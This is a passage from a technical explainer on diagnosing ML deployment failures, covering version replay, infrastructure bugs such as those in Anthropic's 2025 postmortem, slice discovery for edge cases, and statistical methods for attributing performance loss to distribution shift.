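If the earlier version handles the replayed inputs correctly, a change in the inputs can't be the whole explanation. Something that changed between the two versions caused the failure or exposed it. If both versions fail, the latest changes probably didn't cause the failure. An edge case or a distribution shift becomes more plausible, because the inputs may have exposed an old weakness for the first time, but both versions may instead share a fault.

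"Version" here means the whole system, so the investigator should restore the old parts one at a time. Restoring last month's model and preprocessing together would show that one of them matters, but not which. Anthropic used this approach on its instructions to Claude, removing individual lines and measuring the effect. The 16 April change had passed several weeks of internal testing, but one test in a broader set of evaluations showed a 3% drop for both models tried.

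Reviewers should score both replays against the answers that were correct at the time of the failure. The eye clinic's referral threshold changed between March and April, so a reviewer who applied April's rule to a photograph from March could mark both the old model and the new one wrong for an answer that was correct in March.

### Faults that look like edge cases or drift

Engineers often call a gradual distribution shift "drift". Several ordinary faults produce the same symptoms, and each has a fairly simple check.

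Preprocessing may differ between training and use. Suppose the eye clinic's model learned from photographs stored with red first, then green and blue, while the live software sends blue first. Every photograph then differs from the training data because red and blue are swapped, although the cameras and patients are the same. An engineer can find the fault by running one raw photograph through both pipelines and comparing the resulting pixel values. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) recommends using the same transformation code in both places. That removes differences in the code, but another module could still send temperatures in Celsius to a model trained on Fahrenheit. *Are We Lost in the Woods?* (2026) describes a tool that analyses a program's code for preprocessing differences between training and validation, but not between training and live use.

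A bug in the software that runs the model can look like edge-case brittleness. *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an engine that split strings such as "china" into the wrong tokens. A system with this bug does well on ordinary text but fails consistently on a few words. Adding training examples would be the wrong fix. An engineer can check for such a bug by running the same model file in its original software. If the two outputs differ by more than rounding can explain, the engine is probably at fault.

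A silent model update can look like a change in users' behaviour. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) records that developers noticed unannounced changes in GPT-4's coding style and handling of instructions in March 2023. They found out through forum reports about 168 hours after the changes began. Forum reports can't establish that the model itself changed, since a routing or configuration fault can cause similar complaints. Dated answers to fixed test prompts are better evidence.

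A stale data source resembles concept shift. If a chatbot looks up regulations in an index that nobody has refreshed, it will give last year's rule. The right answer has changed, but the operator needs to update the index rather than retrain the model. Running the question again with the current documents will distinguish the two problems.

The metric may also be wrong. One of the bugs that Liu and colleagues collected inflated a performance measure by reading microseconds as seconds. A faulty metric can also hide a real decline, so an investigator should have people score a sample of outputs before trusting the metric, whether or not it shows a decline.

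### Three infrastructure bugs at Anthropic

In early August 2025, some users reported that Claude's answers had become worse. Anthropic couldn't at first distinguish these reports from ordinary variation in feedback, but opened an investigation in late August as they became more frequent. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes the problems to three overlapping bugs.

The first was a routing error. From 5 August, Anthropic's software sent about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for very long inputs. A routine change to load balancing on 29 August sent many more short requests to those servers, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of the model's requests were misrouted. About 30% of Claude Code users during the period had at least one message misrouted. Later messages in a conversation tended to go to the same server as the first, so some users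 had a run of poor answers while others noticed nothing.

Numerically, this resembles the rare slice that grew to 5% of inputs. The share of requests the system handled badly rose twentyfold, but these were requests sent to the wrong server, and the requests themselves need not have changed. An analyst who sliced the data by topic might have seen errors rise in every topic and suspected the model, whereas slicing by server would have pointed to the fault.

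The second bug came from a misconfiguration on 25 August that occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. A user who asked a question in English might find Thai characters in the middle of the answer, and some generated programs contained obvious syntax errors. Someone who saw only one such conversation might have searched the prompt for something unusual. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September.

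The third bug was the hardest to find. Claude calculates a probability for each possible next token and then picks one at random from the more likely ones. Anthropic's models calculated these probabilities with 16-bit numbers, but the compiler (the program that translates code into instructions for the chip) converted some operations to 32-bit. Different parts of the calculation could therefore produce different results for which token was most probable, and that token was sometimes dropped. In December 2024, engineers found a case of this and added a workaround. In August 2025, they rewrote the code to fix the mismatch and removed the workaround, believing they no longer needed it. But the workaround had also been hiding another bug, in a fast approximate method for finding the most probable tokens, which sometimes returned completely wrong results.

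Replay did not reliably reproduce this bug. It appeared only with certain batch sizes and model configurations, and also depended on which operations ran before and after it and whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could succeed once and fail the next time. An earlier version of the code would have passed because it still contained the workaround. An investigator would have been right to suspect the August rewrite, but the rewrite exposed the faulty code rather than introducing it.

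Anthropic normally runs benchmarks and releases changes to a small group first, and it gives several reasons why these checks missed the bugs. Its evaluations were noisy, and Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so a damaged answer could still score well. The bugs also caused different symptoms at different rates on different platforms. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback, so they lacked many of the failing examples they needed. A company with similar rules should decide in advance how users can consent to share a failed conversation.

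The account is unusually detailed but incomplete, and it comes from the company that made the errors. Anthropic doesn't report how often misrouted requests produced bad answers, or what share of requests the second and third bugs affected, so outsiders can't tell how much each bug contributed to the complaints. Anthropic never reproduced the third bug on Sonnet 4 and reversed the change there as a precaution. The postmortem also gives two dates for the third bug's release, 25 August and 26 August. Investigators should take such dates from deployment logs where they can.

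### What studies of many incidents can establish

Ranganathan and colleagues sorted their 156 incidents, which cover all high-severity incidents from April to June 2025, into four categories. Most were failures of the inference engine, the software that runs the trained model. These accounted for 94 incidents (60%) and were mostly timeouts and exhausted resources. Infrastructure accounted for 31 (20%), model configuration for 25 (16%) and operational failures, such as badly set alerts, for 6 (4%). When engineers relabeled 31 incidents, their agreement reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

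That agreement shows that engineers can apply the rules consistently, but they could still agree on the wrong cause. If an incident has several causes, the study counts only the one that appears first in the incident summary. Suppose a faulty deployment template leaves a model with too few machines, and the engine runs out of memory. The study counts this as an infrastructure failure if the template comes first in the summary, and as an engine failure if the memory shortage does. The share of incidents attributed to each cause therefore depends partly on how engineers write summaries. Liu and colleagues, who examined 929 bugs in five open-source engines, instead counted a bug under every cause that applied.

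The figures also don't measure how often an apparent edge case is really an engineering fault. None of the four categories covers limits in what the model learned. Every incident in the sample has an error code, so a system that returned fluent but worse answers, as Claude did, would probably not have been included. Liu and colleagues classify only 1% of symptoms as silent errors, but this may be an undercount because people can report only the bugs they notice.

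Bajaj studies the failures that such samples tend to leave out. She calls a system "evaluation blind" if it is failing while its measurements look the same as when it works, and no other signal reveals the problem. In one of her examples, a bug made a widely used training library apply the wrong form of a correction. The usual measure of error kept falling as expected, and a contributor found the bug only by comparing the code with a published specification.

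Bajaj also classified 50 incidents, 36 from public records and 14 composites she constructed. Of the public incidents, 19 (53%) were silent, meaning that no alert fired and someone found the problem through a complaint, an audit or a manual review. Five of those 19 were evaluation failures, which she defines as silent, so they are not independent evidence. Without them, the figure is 14 of 31 (45%).

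A second person labeled 20 of the incidents and agreed with Bajaj on every one, a kappa of 1.00. This is weaker support than it sounds. An annotator who would agree with her on 86% of all incidents still has about a one-in-twenty chance of agreeing on all 20. Bajaj also discloses that she cites a paper by the annotator. More importantly, the test covered only the six categories of failure, and the 53% depends on the judgment that an incident was silent, which was not tested.

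An investigator shouldn't rule out an infrastructure fault just because no alert fired. Bajaj concludes from four public infrastructure incidents, none of them silent, that ordinary monitoring of error rates is enough to catch such failures promptly. Anthropic's routing bug is a counterexample. It began on 5 August and was found by an investigation that followed weeks of user complaints.

### From replay result to next test

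The table assumes that the investigator has run enough replays to detect a fault at the rate users reported.

| Same version | Earlier version | Likely explanation | Next test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails every time | Passes | A change between the versions caused or exposed the failure | Undo the changes one at a time |
| Fails every time | Fails every time | An old weakness, or a fault that both versions share | Compare preprocessing, check data sources and run the model in its original software; if these find nothing, test for an edge case or a shift |
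| Fails sometimes | Passes | A change introduced or exposed an intermittent fault | Compare failure rates by server, chip, batch size and number format |
| Fails sometimes | Fails about as often | Random choice of tokens, or an older intermittent fault | Turn off random choice, fix the batch size and repeat |
| Never fails | Passes | The replay lacks something from the original conditions | Restore the original server, session state and data |
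| Output is right, but the metric records a failure | Same result | The metric or the label is wrong | Score a sample of outputs by hand |

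## Testing whether a failure is an edge case

If replay turns up no engineering fault, an edge case becomes a plausible explanation, but it still needs evidence of its own. The investigator has to show that the system fails repeatedly in some describable kind of situation and does better elsewhere. The situation must also have been rare, but possible, from the start. A reasonable procedure has five steps:

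1. Describe the failing situation as a slice.
2. Vary one feature at a time to find out which ones trigger the failure.
3. Search the logs for every matching encounter, including those that went well.
4. Count the failures and put an interval around the rate.
5. Compare how often the slice occurs now with how often it occurred before release.

### From one failure to a slice

Suppose a driverless car brakes late for a man pushing a wheelchair across a wet road at night. This description is only a guess about which details mattered, so engineers can change each detail separately in a simulator or on a test track. If the car still brakes late on a dry road, but brakes in time by day, and also at night when the man has no wheelchair, they can remove the wet road from the description and keep the darkness and the wheelchair.

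The engineers should also test close variants. If the car also brakes late for a stroller and a shopping cart, the slice is "a person pushing something on wheels at night", which is broader than the accident suggested. *GH-ESD* (2025) points out that people can describe failures at different levels of detail, so one investigator may define one slice where another defines two. The level of detail the engineers choose determines which encounters they count later.

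A model can fail on an object just because the object is simulated, so the tests need a control. If the car in the simulator also brakes late for ordinary pedestrians, the simulation is probably causing the failure.

The most obvious feature of a failing input may not be what triggers the failure. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) examined a bird classifier trained on photographs in which land birds usually appeared on land and water birds on water. The model still classified about 80% of land birds on water correctly, so a water background alone was usually not enough to cause an error. In one group of failures, the model had also misjudged the bird as medium-sized. About 94% of the medium-sized birds in the data were water birds, as were practically all the medium-sized birds beside a lake. An engineer who varied only the background would have missed the effect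 of the misjudged size.

### Hidden subgroups in medical images

Sometimes an investigator has hundreds of errors and doesn't know what they have in common. Radiology researchers ran into this problem early. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) named it hidden stratification. A dataset contains subsets that nobody has labeled, and a model can do badly on one of them while its overall score stays high.

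Their best-known example is a model that detects pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, in chest X-rays. They measured it by AUC, the chance that a model gives a random diseased image a higher score than a random healthy one. The AUC was 0.87 overall, but 0.94 for patients with a chest drain and 0.77 for those without. Doctors usually treat the condition with a drain, so the model did worse on patients who had not yet been treated and were still in danger.

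Untreated patients made up 20% of the pneumothorax cases in the test set and would be the main ones in a clinic that wants to find new cases, so it would be wrong to call them an edge case. Subtle hip fractures are closer to one. A different model found 98.1% of all hip fractures but only 90.0% of the subtle ones, which made up 6% of the total. There were only 38 subtle fractures, though, so the 90.0% figure is based on about four misses.

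Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried three ways to find such subsets. A specialist can list and label them in advance, but may leave out the one that matters. A specialist can also look through the errors for a pattern, which is how a radiologist noticed the missing drains. The third way is to have software sort the images into clusters. A simple algorithm produced one group with many errors, in which 17% of the images showed drains, and one with few errors, in which 84% did. On limb X-rays, the same algorithm barely separated the images with metal implants, which made up 29% of one group and 26% of the other.

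### Automated slice discovery

Later tools build on the clustering approach. Most of them work roughly as follows:

1. **Embed the inputs.** Software turns each labeled test image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar images get similar numbers. A tool called Domino takes them from CLIP, a separate model that relates images to text. Another, PlaneSpot, takes them from the model under investigation and compresses them to two dimensions.
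2. **Cluster by error.** The tool groups images that are close together and on which the model makes similar mistakes. PlaneSpot does this by adding the model's confidence as a third coordinate. It then ranks the groups by their error rate multiplied by their number of errors.
3. **Describe the clusters.** A person looks at each group and writes down what its images share, such as "broccoli on pizza". Some tools leave this to a language model.

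The description is only a hypothesis. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested how often such hypotheses are correct. They showed 15 computer science students sets of photographs in which a model often failed to detect an object, such as a train or a giraffe. The sets came from Domino, PlaneSpot, or random samples of the model's errors. The students wrote 180 descriptions of where the model did worse. The researchers looked for other photographs that fitted each description and found enough to check 136 of the descriptions. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on the matching photographs was at least 20 percentage points below its accuracy on that object in general.

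By this standard, 27% of the descriptions based on Domino's slices were spurious, compared with 51% for PlaneSpot's slices and 65% for random errors. Only Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant. The 20-point threshold is demanding, so some of the rejected descriptions may point to smaller but real weaknesses.

Descriptions that fitted most of the photographs on display were no more likely to be correct. Those that fitted at least 15 of the 20 were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all descriptions based on the two tools. The three students who saw each slice agreed on its description for only a quarter of the slices.

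*Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) explains how a coherent slice can mislead. Suppose a model correctly handles 90% of photographs of zebras with people. A tool that searches for errors may return only the other 10%, and anyone who looks at them will wrongly conclude that the model always fails on zebras with people.

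They also tested four tools on 100 sets of synthetic images, using models in which they had planted weaknesses. Only 2% to 9% of the reported slices were false, but this test was easier because the models got nearly everything wrong inside the planted slices and nearly everything right outside them, and nobody had to put the slices into words. The figures also leave out cases in which a tool found none of the weaknesses. On real photographs, the tools found only 9% to 48% of the planted weaknesses, and they did worse on the more specific ones. An investigator therefore can't rule out an edge case just because a slice discovery tool found nothing.

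The tools can still find weaknesses that ordinary records miss. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) observes that clinically important failures don't always correspond to the information developers have about patients. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) used a dataset of 223,228 chest X-rays to study a model that detects enlarged hearts. Its accuracy on the test images ranged from 80% to 94% across groups based on recorded facts such as age, sex and camera angle, and from 61% to 92% across 15 groups that an algorithm discovered.

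The worst group is less informative than it looks because the algorithm used the model's own predictions to form the groups. The model labeled nearly every heart in this group as enlarged, so it correctly identified 98% of the enlarged hearts but only 2% of the normal ones. The group shows that the model is often wrong where it nearly always predicts disease, but it doesn't show what in the images caused the errors. Two other groups both featured support devices such as tubes, yet the share of enlarged hearts the model caught differed between them by 24 percentage points, and none of the recorded facts explained the difference.

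Some failures may never form a cluster. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) notes that engineers train neural networks to ignore irrelevant variation, such as small differences in how a machine takes an image. If such a difference causes errors anyway, it may barely show up in the embedding.

Konforti and colleagues propose a method that comes closer to what an investigator needs. It works only on models that first predict named features and then use them to choose a label. In one group of failures on photographs of faces, the model recognized the important features correctly but still chose the wrong label. The photographs showed men with blond hair and without a big nose. About 1.5% of the men had this combination, while the corresponding group made up 22% of the women. Each feature was familiar but the combination was rare,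 which fits an edge case. In another group, the model failed to recognize a common feature, misreading the digit 3 as a 2.

### Counting matching encounters

Once the investigator has a description of the suspected edge case, they can search the logs for encounters that match it, and the search must include successes as well as failures. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) argues for collecting all the relevant examples to test a hypothesis, because a model that does badly on a discovered slice often does no worse than usual on the full set of examples that fit the description.

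The search shouldn't rely on the failing system's own labels. If the car's software doesn't recognize wheelchairs in the dark, searching its logs for "wheelchair" will return mostly encounters the car handled well. A separate model can rank the footage by how well it matches a written description, and people can check the results. They should also check a random sample of the footage the search rejected, to estimate how many encounters the search missed. If the fleet saves footage only after hard braking or a crash, there may be no record of the uneventful encounters, and the operator will have to start recording a random sample.

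Suppose the search finds 400 crossings by people pushing something on wheels at night, and the car braked late in two of them. The failure rate is 0.5%, but with so few failures, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.06% to 1.8%. If the car brakes late in 0.1% of all other crossings, that rate is inside the interval, and 400 crossings at that rate would include two or more failures about 6% of the time. The logs alone would be weak evidence that these crossings are harder for the car than the rest.

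The count is even weaker evidence if one of the two failures is the accident that prompted the investigation, since the investigator then chose the slice because it contained a failure. Without the accident, there is one failure in 399 encounters, and the interval runs from about 0.006% to 1.4%. These intervals also assume that the encounters are independent. If 300 of them involved the same man outside the same hospital, the uncertainty is greater than the intervals show.

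A low rate in the logs can also mean that the slice is too broad. If the car brakes late in nearly every staged test but in only two of 400 real encounters, the staged tests probably share a feature that the description leaves out. Perhaps the test track has no street lights. If ten of the 400 real encounters took place on unlit roads, including both failures, the rate for that narrower slice is 20%. But an investigator can always raise the rate by narrowing a slice around known failures, so they need to test the new description on new encounters or with more staged tests.

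If there are no failures in *n* encounters, the failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. If each encounter fails with probability *p*, the chance of no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. A system with no failures in 400 encounters could therefore still have a failure rate of 0.75%, which is higher than the 0.5% in the example.

### Checking that the case was rare

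A small number of failures can come from a common situation that the system usually handles well or from a rare one that it usually gets wrong. Investigators and companies often call a case rare just because they have seen few failures of that kind. For example, they can tell little about how rarely driverless cars meet stopped school buses from the number the cars pass illegally, unless they also know how many the cars meet.

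In the wheelchair example, suppose the 400 encounters come from 400,000 logged crossings, or 0.1%. In test drives before release, 12 of 10,000 crossings matched the description, or 0.12%, with an interval of roughly 0.06% to 0.21%, so there is no sign that the slice has become more common. If only one test-drive crossing had matched, the earlier share would probably have been below 0.06%. The slice would then appear to have grown, and distribution shift would be part of the explanation, as in the decomposition of the error rate into mix and rate terms.

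The comparison can mislead if the earlier data are unrepresentative. If the company did most of its test driving by day, night crossings would seem to have become more common on the first day of service, even though their actual frequency had not changed. The company's choice of test drives would then be a contributing factor in the failure.

A case can be important even if its share is low. Rahmani and colleagues adopt a definition under which a rare situation still needs attention if a full-scale fleet will meet it often enough for it to be a problem. They also distinguish edge cases from anomalies. A strange object far from the road is an anomaly, but it poses no difficulty for the car.

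### Whether testing should have included the case

Even a rare case may have been easy to foresee, and combinatorial coverage is one way to check. Testers list the conditions that matter, such as weather, lighting and type of road user, and divide each into a few values. They then measure the share of possible combinations that their tests included. For combinations of *t* values, this share is called *t*-way coverage, so 2-way coverage is the share of pairs tested.

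With ten conditions and three values each, there are 59,049 complete scenarios but only 405 pairs of values. Each test contains 45 pairs, so a couple of dozen well-chosen tests can include them all. There are 17,010 combinations of four values, and each test contains 210, so engineers would need at least 81 tests to cover them.

*Autonomous Systems*, a page from the US national measurement laboratory, NIST, says that nearly all failures involve at most six factors. Its example is a fatal crash in which a car in autonomous mode hit a white truck. Four factors combined: the truck's color, its height, its angle to the car and a bright sky. Each is easy to imagine, and a test plan with 4-way coverage of them would have included the combination. However, the evidence for a limit of six comes largely from conventional software. A neural network responds to thousands of pixels, so there is less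 reason to expect its failures to depend on a handful of conditions that people can name.

In *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022) tried the idea on a model that reads handwritten digits. They trained it on upright digits, then tested it on 10,000 digits rotated by 15 degrees. Of these images, 161 contained at least one pair of feature values missing from the upright data. The model got 81% of the 161 right, compared with 96% of the others. Coverage picked out harder images, but those images produced only about 31 errors, while the covered images produced nearly 400.

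Cody and colleagues offer an only partly convincing rebuttal to critics who claimed that coverage isn't correlated with test errors. As they increased the rotation of the digits from 15 to 90 degrees, accuracy fell from 95% to 17%, but the share of pairs in the rotated images that was missing from the upright data stayed between 5% and 10%. The share of pairs in the upright data that was missing from the rotated images did rise steadily, but that correlation disappeared when they left out one of their four features.

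A gap in coverage is evidence that testing was incomplete, but full coverage doesn't show that the system was safe. The list of conditions used to measure coverage should come from documents written before the failure, such as the operational design domain. If an investigator adds "wheelchair" to the list because the accident involved one, the tests will appear to have missed it. If "person pushing an object" and "unlit road" were already on the list and nobody tested them together, the investigator should count the gap in testing as a contributing factor.

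### Repairing an edge-case failure

The usual fix, retraining on more examples, depends on describing the slice correctly. Johnson and colleagues warn that a company that gathers images of snow for a model that actually works well in snow may waste its effort or even make the model worse on other groups.

Retraining a model to repair one slice can improve or worsen its performance on others. Plumb and colleagues cite research in which techniques that fixed a single weakness often worsened others. In *HiBug2* (2025), repairing one slice also improved the model on slices that shared some of its features. Engineers should therefore retest every known slice after a repair.

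An explicit rule may be quicker. The company could program the car to slow down at night whenever its sensors detect something near its path that the software can't classify. The model then doesn't need to recognize a wheelchair, but the sensors still have to detect it, and the car may brake unnecessarily for plastic bags.

The company can also restrict the system's use, for example by keeping the cars off unlit roads at night. This works immediately, even if engineers don't know exactly why the car failed. But the cars will no longer encounter the difficult situation in normal use, so engineers will need staged tests or supervised drives to find out whether a later repair works.

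Checking a repair can require a lot of data. If the failure rate was 0.5% and the repair did nothing, the car would still have about a 13% chance of getting through 400 encounters without a failure. It takes about 600 encounters without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the rate is now below 0.5%. These must be new encounters, since a retrained model may do well on the old ones only because it learned from them.

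### Whether new rare cases replace the old ones

Koopman, Kane and Black argue that the supply of rare defects is practically endless, which is a serious objection to all of these repairs. The objection holds if every failure is of a different kind, but not if the same kinds of situation cause many failures each. Suppose two fleets each have 1,000 failures a year. In the first, 50 kinds of situation cause 20 failures each, so fixing ten of them prevents 200 failures. In the second, every failure is of a different kind, so fixing ten kinds prevents at most ten failures.

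Investigators can estimate the chance that a fleet's next failure will be of a new kind. Under a statistical rule developed by Alan Turing and I. J. Good, this chance is roughly the share of past failures whose kind has occurred only once. If 150 of 200 recorded failures are one of a kind, there is about a 75% chance that the next will be of a new kind. The result depends on how finely investigators divide failures into kinds, so they should define the categories before counting and try more than one level of detail.

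Defenders of repair can also reply that engineers don't have to fix rare cases one at a time. Wheelchairs, strollers and shopping carts may all expose the same weakness. *HiBug2* reports improvement on overlapping slices of data, which suggests that one repair can sometimes help with several rare cases. A rule to slow down for anything unfamiliar, or a ban on driving on unlit roads, can prevent failures that nobody has listed.

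This reply is persuasive when rare cases share a cause or when the system can detect that it is in trouble. It is weaker when the system is confidently wrong. If most new failures are unrelated and the car gives no sign of uncertainty before them, the company has little reason to expect the next targeted repair to make the fleet much safer. Restricting where the cars drive is then the better option.

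## Testing whether a distribution shift caused a failure

Blaming a failure on distribution shift involves three claims: the data changed, performance fell, and the change caused the fall. The first two can be true when the third is false. Suppose the eye clinic's model starts missing disease in the week the new camera arrives, and the new photographs are darker. The clinic also installed a software update that week. The update may have caused the failure, and the model may read dark photographs well.

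### Did the data change?

A two-sample test measures how far apart two sets of data are and compares this with the gap that chance would produce. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test does this for a single number, such as the average brightness of a photograph. For each brightness level, the analyst calculates the share of old photographs and the share of new photographs that are darker than that level. The largest gap between the two shares is the test statistic, D. If nothing has changed and each set has n photographs, D exceeds about 1.36 × √(2/n) only 5% of the time.

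This threshold shrinks as the samples grow. With 100 photographs in each set, a gap has to reach about 19 percentage points to count as a change. With 10,000 it has to reach 1.9 points, and with a million only 0.19, so an operator with enough data will detect differences that are too small to matter. Testing many features also adds false alarms. If an analyst tests 50 unrelated features at the 5% level, there is a 92% chance of at least one alarm even when nothing has changed.

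Other tests compare whole records at once. The maximum mean discrepancy test compares the average value of each function in a large family between the two sets of records and takes the largest difference. An analyst can also train a classifier to tell old records from new ones. If it does better than chance on records left out of its training, the two sets differ, and the features it relies on indicate what changed.

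Many distribution shifts have no effect on a particular model, and some improve its performance, as *Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2023) points out. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with simulated data in which two variables changed and accuracy fell by 5.4%. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test flagged both variables, even though the model didn't use one of them and that variable had no effect on the outcome.

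The tests can also miss changes that matter. In another of these simulations, the inputs changed only for a subgroup with extreme values. The maximum mean discrepancy test detected the change in 46% of runs, and a different test never did. No test of the inputs alone can detect a pure concept shift, such as the clinic's new referral threshold.

### Did performance fall?

To measure performance, the investigator needs the correct answers for both periods, and these may arrive late. A bank, for example, can wait years to learn whether a borrower repays. One solution is to have experts label a random sample from each period. The same experts should label both samples, using the rule that applied in each period and without knowing the model's answers.

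Suppose the model was right on 900 of 1,000 old photographs and on 430 of 500 new ones. Accuracy fell by four percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.4 to 7.6 points. The drop is probably real, but it may be too small to explain a sudden run of missed cases.

A small drop in average accuracy can hide a much larger drop in a subgroup. Counts of alerts or complaints are poor substitutes for accuracy because they can rise while the model works as well as before.

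### DISDE

Cai and colleagues call their method for dividing up a loss of performance DISDE, short for "distribution shift decomposition". The investigator needs the model and labeled data from both settings, though the new setting can supply too little data to train a new model. The method has four steps:

1. Train a classifier to tell which setting each record comes from.
2. Give the most weight to records that this classifier finds hard to place. These records form the shared population.
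3. Estimate the model's error in the old population, in the shared population with old outcomes, in the shared population with new outcomes, and in the new population.
4. Subtract each figure from the next. The middle difference measures concept shift, and the other two measure covariate shift.

Cai and colleagues deliberately caused the employment model's drop in accuracy, from 70% in West Virginia to 61% in Maryland, by leaving education out of the data. People in Maryland tend to be more educated, and education affects employment, so people with identical records had different chances of having a job in the two states. DISDE attributed a substantial part of this drop to concept shift. When the researchers added education and retrained the model on West Virginia data, its accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%.

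The effect of education on employment could have been the same in both states. The share of educated people differed, which would have counted as covariate shift if the data had included education. A large concept term can therefore mean either that the right answers changed or that some unrecorded factor changed.

DISDE requires overlap between the two settings. If a classifier can always distinguish photographs taken by the clinic's old and new cameras, the shared population is almost empty, and the estimate of concept shift depends on a few unusual photographs.

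The result also depends on which features the analyst uses. Cai and colleagues compared two models that classify land use from satellite images, both trained on images from before 2013 and tested on images from 2016 onwards. For an ordinary model, covariate shift accounted for most of the performance loss. The second model was trained with a technique meant to make its internal features similar for old and new images. It did no better on the new images, and most of its loss was attributed to concept shift instead. The images and their correct labels were the same for both models, so an investigator who reports "concept shift" should also report the features used.

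### Shapley attribution

DISDE separates covariate shift from concept shift, but a hospital may want to know whether a change in patients' ages, blood tests or treatment made the model worse. Zhang and colleagues use the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a group's winnings among its members according to what each adds. They treat the distributions that may have changed as the members and the change in the model's error as the winnings.

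The investigator needs the model, labeled data from both settings and a causal graph, which is a diagram of which variables influence which. The graph splits the data into parts, such as the distribution of age and the distribution of blood pressure at each age. The steps are then:

1. List the parts that may have changed.
2. For every combination of parts, estimate what the error would be if only those had changed, by reweighting the old records to resemble the new setting in those respects.
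3. Change the parts one at a time in every possible order, and average how much error each part adds when its turn comes.

The shares add up to the whole change in error, and a part that didn't change gets no share. Ten parts have 1,024 combinations, so analysts need approximations for larger problems.

The averaging in step 3 can hide differences between the orders. For the pedestrian detector with the new camera, extra night driving either added 0.8 percentage points of error or removed 0.4, depending on the order, so its Shapley share is +0.2 points. Investigators should also look at the result for each order, as Quintero and colleagues advise.

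Zhang and colleagues tested the method on a model that predicts deaths in intensive care. They trained the model on patients in the Midwestern United States, after removing many of the older ones to create a known shift, and applied it to patients in the South. The method attributed 29.5% of the rise in error to age. When they added more older Midwestern patients and retrained the model, the performance gap between the regions shrank by 36.6%. This worked better than retraining on the 250 Southern patients in the experiment or on the combined original data from both regions. The experiment shows that the method can find a known shift, but not whether the 29.5% figure is accurate, because the true share due to age is unknown.

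The method assumes that the causal graph is correct, that the data includes every relevant variable, and that everything in the new setting also appeared in the old one. Leaving education out of the employment data would violate the second assumption, and a disease the clinic had never seen would violate the third.

The direction of the arrows in the graph also matters. Disease changes how an eye looks, so if disease becomes more common, the resulting drop in performance should be attributed to that increase. An analyst who draws the arrow from the photograph to the disease would split the same drop between a change in the photographs and a change in what they indicate about disease. Zhang and colleagues note that data alone generally can't determine the direction, so someone who understands the subject has to draw the graph.

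### SHIFT

Singh and colleagues designed a method called SHIFT to find subgroups that a change has hit hard. It needs labeled data from both settings but no detailed causal graph. The investigator decides in advance how small a subgroup is worth considering and how large a loss is worth acting on, and then:

1. uses part of the data to search for a subgroup badly affected by covariate shift and another badly affected by concept shift
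2. uses the rest of the data to test whether the loss in each subgroup exceeds the chosen limit
3. if it does, tests whether a change in one variable, or a few, can account for the loss.

Separate data for the search and the test prevents the investigator from confirming a subgroup that stood out only by bad luck.

In one experiment, a model for predicting unplanned readmissions was moved from an academic hospital to a safety-net hospital, which treats patients whether or not they can pay. Accuracy fell by 6.1% on average, but by 15.4% in a subgroup containing 41.8% of the new hospital's patients. The number of emergency department visits was the leading explanation for both covariate and concept shift.

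Singh and colleagues suggest that when the same variable explains both kinds of shift, its definition may have changed. In this case, the two hospitals extracted the number of visits from their records in different ways, which made their patients appear different. After the researchers corrected this, covariate shift no longer caused a significant loss in any subgroup.

With a small sample, SHIFT's first stage may miss a real shift. In a simulation with a concept shift in one subgroup, it detected the shift in only 56% of runs, though the two tests it was compared with did worse. The second stage keeps a variable as a possible explanation unless the data rules it out, so an investigator with few records may end up with a long list of variables, most of them irrelevant.

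### SGShift

Lyu, Turcan and Wilder (2026), in *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution*, look for the features behind a concept shift. Their method, SGShift, keeps the old model fixed and learns a small correction to it from labeled data in the new setting:

corrected score = old model's score + δ₁x₁ + δ₂x₂ + … + δₚxₚ

Each x is a feature, and each δ is its correction. Fitting minimizes the error on the new data plus a penalty, λ(|δ₁| + |δ₂| + … + |δₚ|), which pushes many corrections to exactly zero. The features with nonzero corrections are the candidate causes. In a stricter version, the analyst adds an artificial copy of each feature, made to have no link of its own to the outcome, and keeps a real feature only if it clearly outperforms its copy.

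Lyu and colleagues altered the effect of randomly chosen features in three healthcare datasets and checked whether SGShift could find them. When they altered only a few, SGShift's strict version ranked an altered feature above an unaltered one 86% to 99% of the time, compared with 64% to 83% for three other methods. On one dataset, it found over half of the altered features with just 100 records from the new setting.

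The method was also applied to real records of COVID-19 patients from before and after the Omicron variant. The top feature was respiratory failure, which had become a weaker predictor of hospitalization. This fits medical evidence that Omicron caused less severe lung disease. But it is fairly easy to find a plausible explanation after seeing the list of features, so the tests with planted changes are stronger evidence for the method.

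SGShift can wrongly attribute an existing flaw in the original model to concept shift. If the model never worked well for older patients and the new setting has more of them, the correction may involve age even though the effect of age hasn't changed. Another version of the method first learns a correction shared by both settings, which helps only if the original model makes similar errors in both.

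To rule out covariate shift, Lyu and colleagues reweighted the data and recovered at most 15% of the lost performance. They concede that the samples were probably too small for reweighting to work well, so this is weak evidence against covariate shift. In a separate study of lupus, they caution that SGShift finds differences in prediction and isn't designed to identify direct biological causes.

### Whether covariate or concept shift does more damage

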